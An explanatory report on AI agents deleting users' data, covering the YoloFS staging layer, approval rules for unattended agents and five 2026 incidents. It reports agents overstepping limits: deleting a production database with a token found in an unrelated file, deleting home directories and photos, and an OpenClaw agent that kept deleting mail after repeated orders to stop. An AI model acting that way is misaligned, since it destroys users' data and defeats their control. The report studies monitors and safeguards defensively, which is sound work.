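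Their system, YoloFS, is a layer between the agent and the computer's files. If the agent runs a command that deletes "exports", the following happens:

1. YoloFS records the deletion in a staging area and leaves the real folder alone. To the agent's later commands, the folder appears to be gone.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command changed.
3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
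4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit them itself.

The commit is now the destructive action, and only a person can carry it out. Git, the usual tool for undoing changes to code, offers less protection because it doesn't track every file and an agent can delete the folder that holds its history.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden side effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. One of these involved a deployment script that copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked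 the user in one.

The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether a user would have caught the last three. In a large project the final list could contain hundreds of changes, and a tired user might approve it as readily as any other prompt.

On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 answers from the user per task, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code, and their success rates were almost the same. The YoloFS count excludes the review at the end. YoloFS did not prompt the user during work inside the project folder.

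Staging can't undo everything. If an agent reads a password, the disclosure can't be reversed, so YoloFS asks before the agent reads sensitive files. Staging also covers only the file system, so an email, a payment or a deletion in a remote database needs its own form of delay, such as an outbox that holds messages until the user releases them.

Staging can also work with a classifier. In the test set-up of *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a model reviews an agent's commands. If the model blocks a command, the software rolls it back and sends the agent the reason. After a false alarm, the agent has to try again, but the user is not interrupted.

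### Agents that run unattended

An agent that works overnight gets no later turn until someone returns. Vendors increasingly design for such use. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

Automatic reviewers don't always cover unattended runs. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise go to a person. If a developer sets approvals to "never", as one might for such a run, the reviewer has nothing to review and only the sandbox limits the agent.

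Claude Code's classifier still runs when nobody is present. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session asks the user to decide, while an unattended session ends. Ending the session protects the data, but the user may return to half-finished work.

Users can approve predictable jobs in advance. Someone who wants old log files removed every night could approve that deletion for one named folder until a set date. Because this approval covers files that don't exist yet, it is broader than consent to one exact action, and it should apply only to data the owner can do without.

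In other jobs, the agent can leave destructive steps until morning. YoloFS holds staged changes for the user and refuses a request to open a sensitive file if nobody answers in time. Nuro, a company that uses Claude Code for overnight research, has its agents return finished code changes for engineers to review the next day. An agent can likewise prepare the call for a payment or a remote deletion and leave it pending. The user's approval in the morning starts the later turn, but the software has to check again that nothing relevant has changed overnight.

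## Incidents in which agents deleted data

In 2026 several people publicly reported that an AI agent had deleted their files, email or database. For five of these cases, this section describes what the user requested, what the agent ran, whether it asked anyone first, and whether the earlier-turn rule would have stopped it. The accounts come mostly from the people who lost the data. A company with its own records has confirmed the deletion only in the first case.

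### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. In April 2026 an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened next:

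1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
2. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program give Railway commands, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of volumes.
3. It sent Railway the command volumeDelete using curl, a general program for sending web requests.
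4. Railway's server deleted the volume, which held the live production database.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had not requested any deletion, and neither the agent nor Railway's server asked for confirmation.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on these points. It adds that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while deletions requested by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to these deletions as well.

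The loss was also smaller than it first appeared. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest usable backup was three months old, but Railway later recovered the whole database. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters.

The earlier-turn rule would have blocked the curl command, because the agent had never asked about it, provided the software recognised the command as destructive. But asking might not have saved the database. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the volume belonged only to staging. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused an action, but if this one is right, the agent would have asked to delete a staging volume, and Crane might have agreed. The command identified the volume only by an ID beginning "3d2c42fb". The question would have been useful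 only if software had looked up the ID and reported that the volume held production data.

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests having the user type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. Typing the name is no safer than a flag that the model can set, and a text message or email helps only if the agent can't read it.

The agent also had written rules, and one that it quoted afterwards forbade destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, so the agent arguably followed that rule as written. A monitor with an equally narrow rule would also have allowed the deletion.

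### 48,218 files behind folder links

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files. The only sources are that post, which is no longer online, and press reports about it.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked the agent to make 11 repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. The agent was to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The last required a new "mirror", a copy of the files for testing. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the project's own script could not refresh the old mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script to clear it out.

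The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location on the same computer. These junctions pointed to the live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the agent wrote the script in Python and meant it not to follow symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer. Junctions are not symbolic links, so the script followed them and deleted the files it found there. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, when it should have deleted only the 7,332 in the mirror.

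The script also destroyed the stored file contents and history in the project's local Git repository. Git could still list 7,221 file paths but could not restore the files. The developer admitted to not having properly used GitHub, which could have kept a copy elsewhere.

None of these reports mentions a confirmation request or gives the permission settings. If the agent did not ask, the earlier-turn rule would have blocked the script until it did. However, the agent had chosen a reasonable action and carried it out with a faulty script. The natural question was "May I delete the old mirror?", and the developer would probably have said yes, since rebuilding the mirror was part of the job.

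A preview could have revealed the fault only if it followed the same links as the deletion. A correct count of the files in the mirror would have given 7,332 and raised no concern, while a trial run of the script would have listed 55,550 files.

### A home directory deleted in a safety test

The developer Sebastien Guillemot was tired of agents filling the disk with temporary files. In *Bad news* (2026), he describes asking Claude Fable to build a mechanism that would give each agent its own part of the temporary folder, /tmp, and clear it later. When he said that part of the code seemed too complicated, the agent began a critical review of its own design without being asked.

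During the review, Anthropic's safety classifier switched the session to Claude Opus 5 and then to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside /tmp could lead a cleanup to delete data elsewhere, much as the junctions did in the previous case. It wrote a deletion script that was supposed to work only inside /tmp, then tested it on Guillemot's real home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. The script deleted the directory.

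Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives a slightly different explanation. According to the article, the script correctly identified the home directory as off limits, but the test's cleanup step then deleted the directory because it used the same variable name as the test. Guillemot wrote only that the safeguard did not work. The article also suggests that Fable might have caught the mistake, but nobody appears to have tested this.

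Many of the files were on GitHub, and another agent, Codex, pieced together others from fragments on the disk. The only sources for the case are Guillemot's posts and the article, whose details seem to come from those posts.

Guillemot doesn't mention in the thread any request for permission to run the test. The earlier-turn rule would have required one if the software had classed a test as destructive. But a question such as "May I test the safe deletion script?" would have sounded harmless. The user needed to know that the test would run a deletion command on the real home directory instead of an empty test folder, which would have worked as well.

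OpenAI has described a similar fault in its own product. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux writes that OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files. The deletions happened most often when Codex had full access to the computer, without a sandbox or Auto-review. The model would try to set HOME, the variable that holds the home directory's path, to a temporary folder, and then delete the real home directory by mistake. Sottiaux doesn't give the exact number of reports, but the vendor's investigation of several is better evidence than a single post.

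### Family photos in Claude Cowork

In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files on a personal computer, to organise the desktop of his wife's computer. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked to delete temporary Office files and Davidov agreed. The agent then deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. This is the only one of the five cases in which the user reported that the agent asked for permission.

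Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent explained that its script had run rm -rf, which deletes a folder and everything in it, on what it had taken for a separate, empty folder. The files bypassed the computer's trash, and iCloud, Apple's online storage, had already copied the deletion. Apple's support staff pointed Davidov to a feature that keeps deleted iCloud files for 30 days, and he recovered the photos.

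It isn't clear whether the agent deleted the photos during the deletion Davidov had approved or in a later step. The agent's explanation suggests that it deleted them later, while reorganising them, without asking first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes the agent as deleting the photos instead of the temporary files, which would mean that the approved deletion removed the wrong files. The entry cites one press report, and all these accounts are based on Davidov's posts.

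In either case, the looser form of the earlier-turn rule would have allowed the deletion, because the agent had asked about deleting something and Davidov had replied. The exact-action rule would have blocked it, because the photo folder was not among the temporary files that Davidov had agreed to delete. The agent would then have had to ask again, and Davidov might have agreed if it had asked to remove "an empty folder". The software could have prevented that mistake by counting the files itself and including the number in the question.

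### The OpenClaw agent that ignored orders to stop

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through a messaging app. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used it for weeks on a small test inbox. In February 2026 Yue asked it to check a real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

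The agent began to delete mail. The screenshot Willison describes shows it running shell commands, including one with a comment about trashing everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of messages to keep. Over three minutes, Yue asked what it was doing and then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued until Yue ran to the computer and ended its processes.

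Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of messages. The number grew as the story was retold, and in Ahmed (2026), *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, a speaker at a technology conference says that the agent deleted the entire inbox.

#### Whether compaction removed the instruction

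According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the resulting summary left out the instruction to wait. This explanation is plausible. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that Yue had given the instruction only in the chat, not in OpenClaw's memory file, MEMORY.md, which survives compaction.

But the explanation is unconfirmed. TechCrunch reports in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not verify what had happened to the inbox. None of these accounts reproduces the summary, which would be the best evidence. Yue had also tried beforehand to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and told a questioner quoted by Windows Central that one might have remained.

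The agent later admitted that it had violated the instruction. Yue had just mentioned the instruction when asking what went wrong, so the admission doesn't show that the agent still had it during the deletions.

Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent kept deleting after Yue told it to stop. Her messages may not have reached the model until it had finished, or the model may have disregarded them. None of her messages consisted only of the word "stop", which is a built-in OpenClaw command according to readers quoted by Tom's Hardware.

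#### What the rule would have done

None of the accounts mentions a confirmation request. If the agent never made one, a monitor enforcing the earlier-turn rule on the agent's shell commands would have blocked the deletions. Compaction would not have affected the monitor, because it reads its own log rather than the shortened conversation.

However, the rule would have failed if the agent had asked first, because any reply satisfies it, even "Do not do that", so this case needed the answered-yes rule.

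Afterwards the agent wrote into its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. An instruction in a file outlasts the conversation, but it works only if the model follows it. PocketOS also kept its instructions in the project's settings, where compaction should not have removed them.

### Deletions inside scripts and shell commands

In all five cases the agent deleted the data through a script or a shell command. None of the accounts describes a call to a tool with a name like delete_file or drop_database, so a monitor that checked only for such names would have missed all five deletions.

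A filter on the text of shell commands could catch `rm -rf` or the word "volumeDelete", but would probably miss a command that only starts a Python script. Even if the filter also checked the script, the text may not show which files the script will delete. For example, a command to delete the folder stored in the variable HOME looks the same whether HOME points to a temporary folder or to the user's own files.

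The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* reports that in July 2026 Claude Code tried to clear a cache at the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. The command named the cache's location, but a mistake with quotation marks left a variable empty, so it began to delete everything from the top of the file system. Such a command could mislead both a filter and a person asked to approve it, who would have seen a path to a cache. The article relies on one user's report on GitHub, and it doesn't convincingly explain how a command run from a restricted account could delete so much.

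In most of the five cases, the agent's description of its action would also have been wrong or incomplete, as the table shows.

| Case | What the agent apparently meant to delete | What it deleted |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A volume used only for staging | The production volume |
| Mirror | 7,332 old test files | Those files and 48,218 live ones |
| Guillemot | Nothing outside /tmp | The home directory |
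| Cowork | An empty folder | 15 years of photos |
| OpenClaw | Old mail not on its list | Apparently the same |

In the first four cases, the agent could have repeated its mistake in an honest confirmation question, and the user would have had little reason to refuse. In the OpenClaw case, an ordinary confirmation question would probably have been enough to prevent the deletion, because the agent was doing what it intended and Yue objected as soon as she saw what it was doing.

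A check is more reliable where the data is stored, because the file system or the hosting company's server receives the actual target, whichever script or command the agent used. Railway's 48-hour delay and staging file changes for review both work this way. The storage system has no information about what the user approved, so the application still has to pass on the consent record or show the user the result.

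The deletion at PocketOS was so quick that a user could hardly have interrupted it. At the Mythic Society, the deletion ran for about four minutes, and according to The CyberSec Guru, Claude Code's safety classifier twice blocked the agent's attempts to stop it. The user shut the system down by hand. A monitor should therefore allow commands that halt the agent's own work, and the user needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the model.

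### What the reports leave out

These cases do not show how common such losses are, because nobody has counted the agents that ran without deleting anything important or the losses that went unreported. Publicity also depends on who was involved. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed, partly because Yue works on AI safety. A company that loses a customer's data may prefer to keep quiet.

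The AI Incident Database collects such cases, but an entry is not an independent investigation. Its entry on Yue's inbox, *Incident 1542* (2026), uses the word "reportedly" and lists one press article. Users can also blame the wrong program. One developer publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping uncommitted work, but later traced the losses to a tool of their own running on the same computer.

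The reports also cannot show how many deletions confirmation requests prevented. A user who refuses a mistaken deletion keeps the data and has little reason to post about it. A confirmation request preceded a loss in only one of these five cases, but that is not evidence of how often requests fail. To estimate how often they work, a vendor would have to examine the destructive calls that users refused and determine which would have caused a loss.
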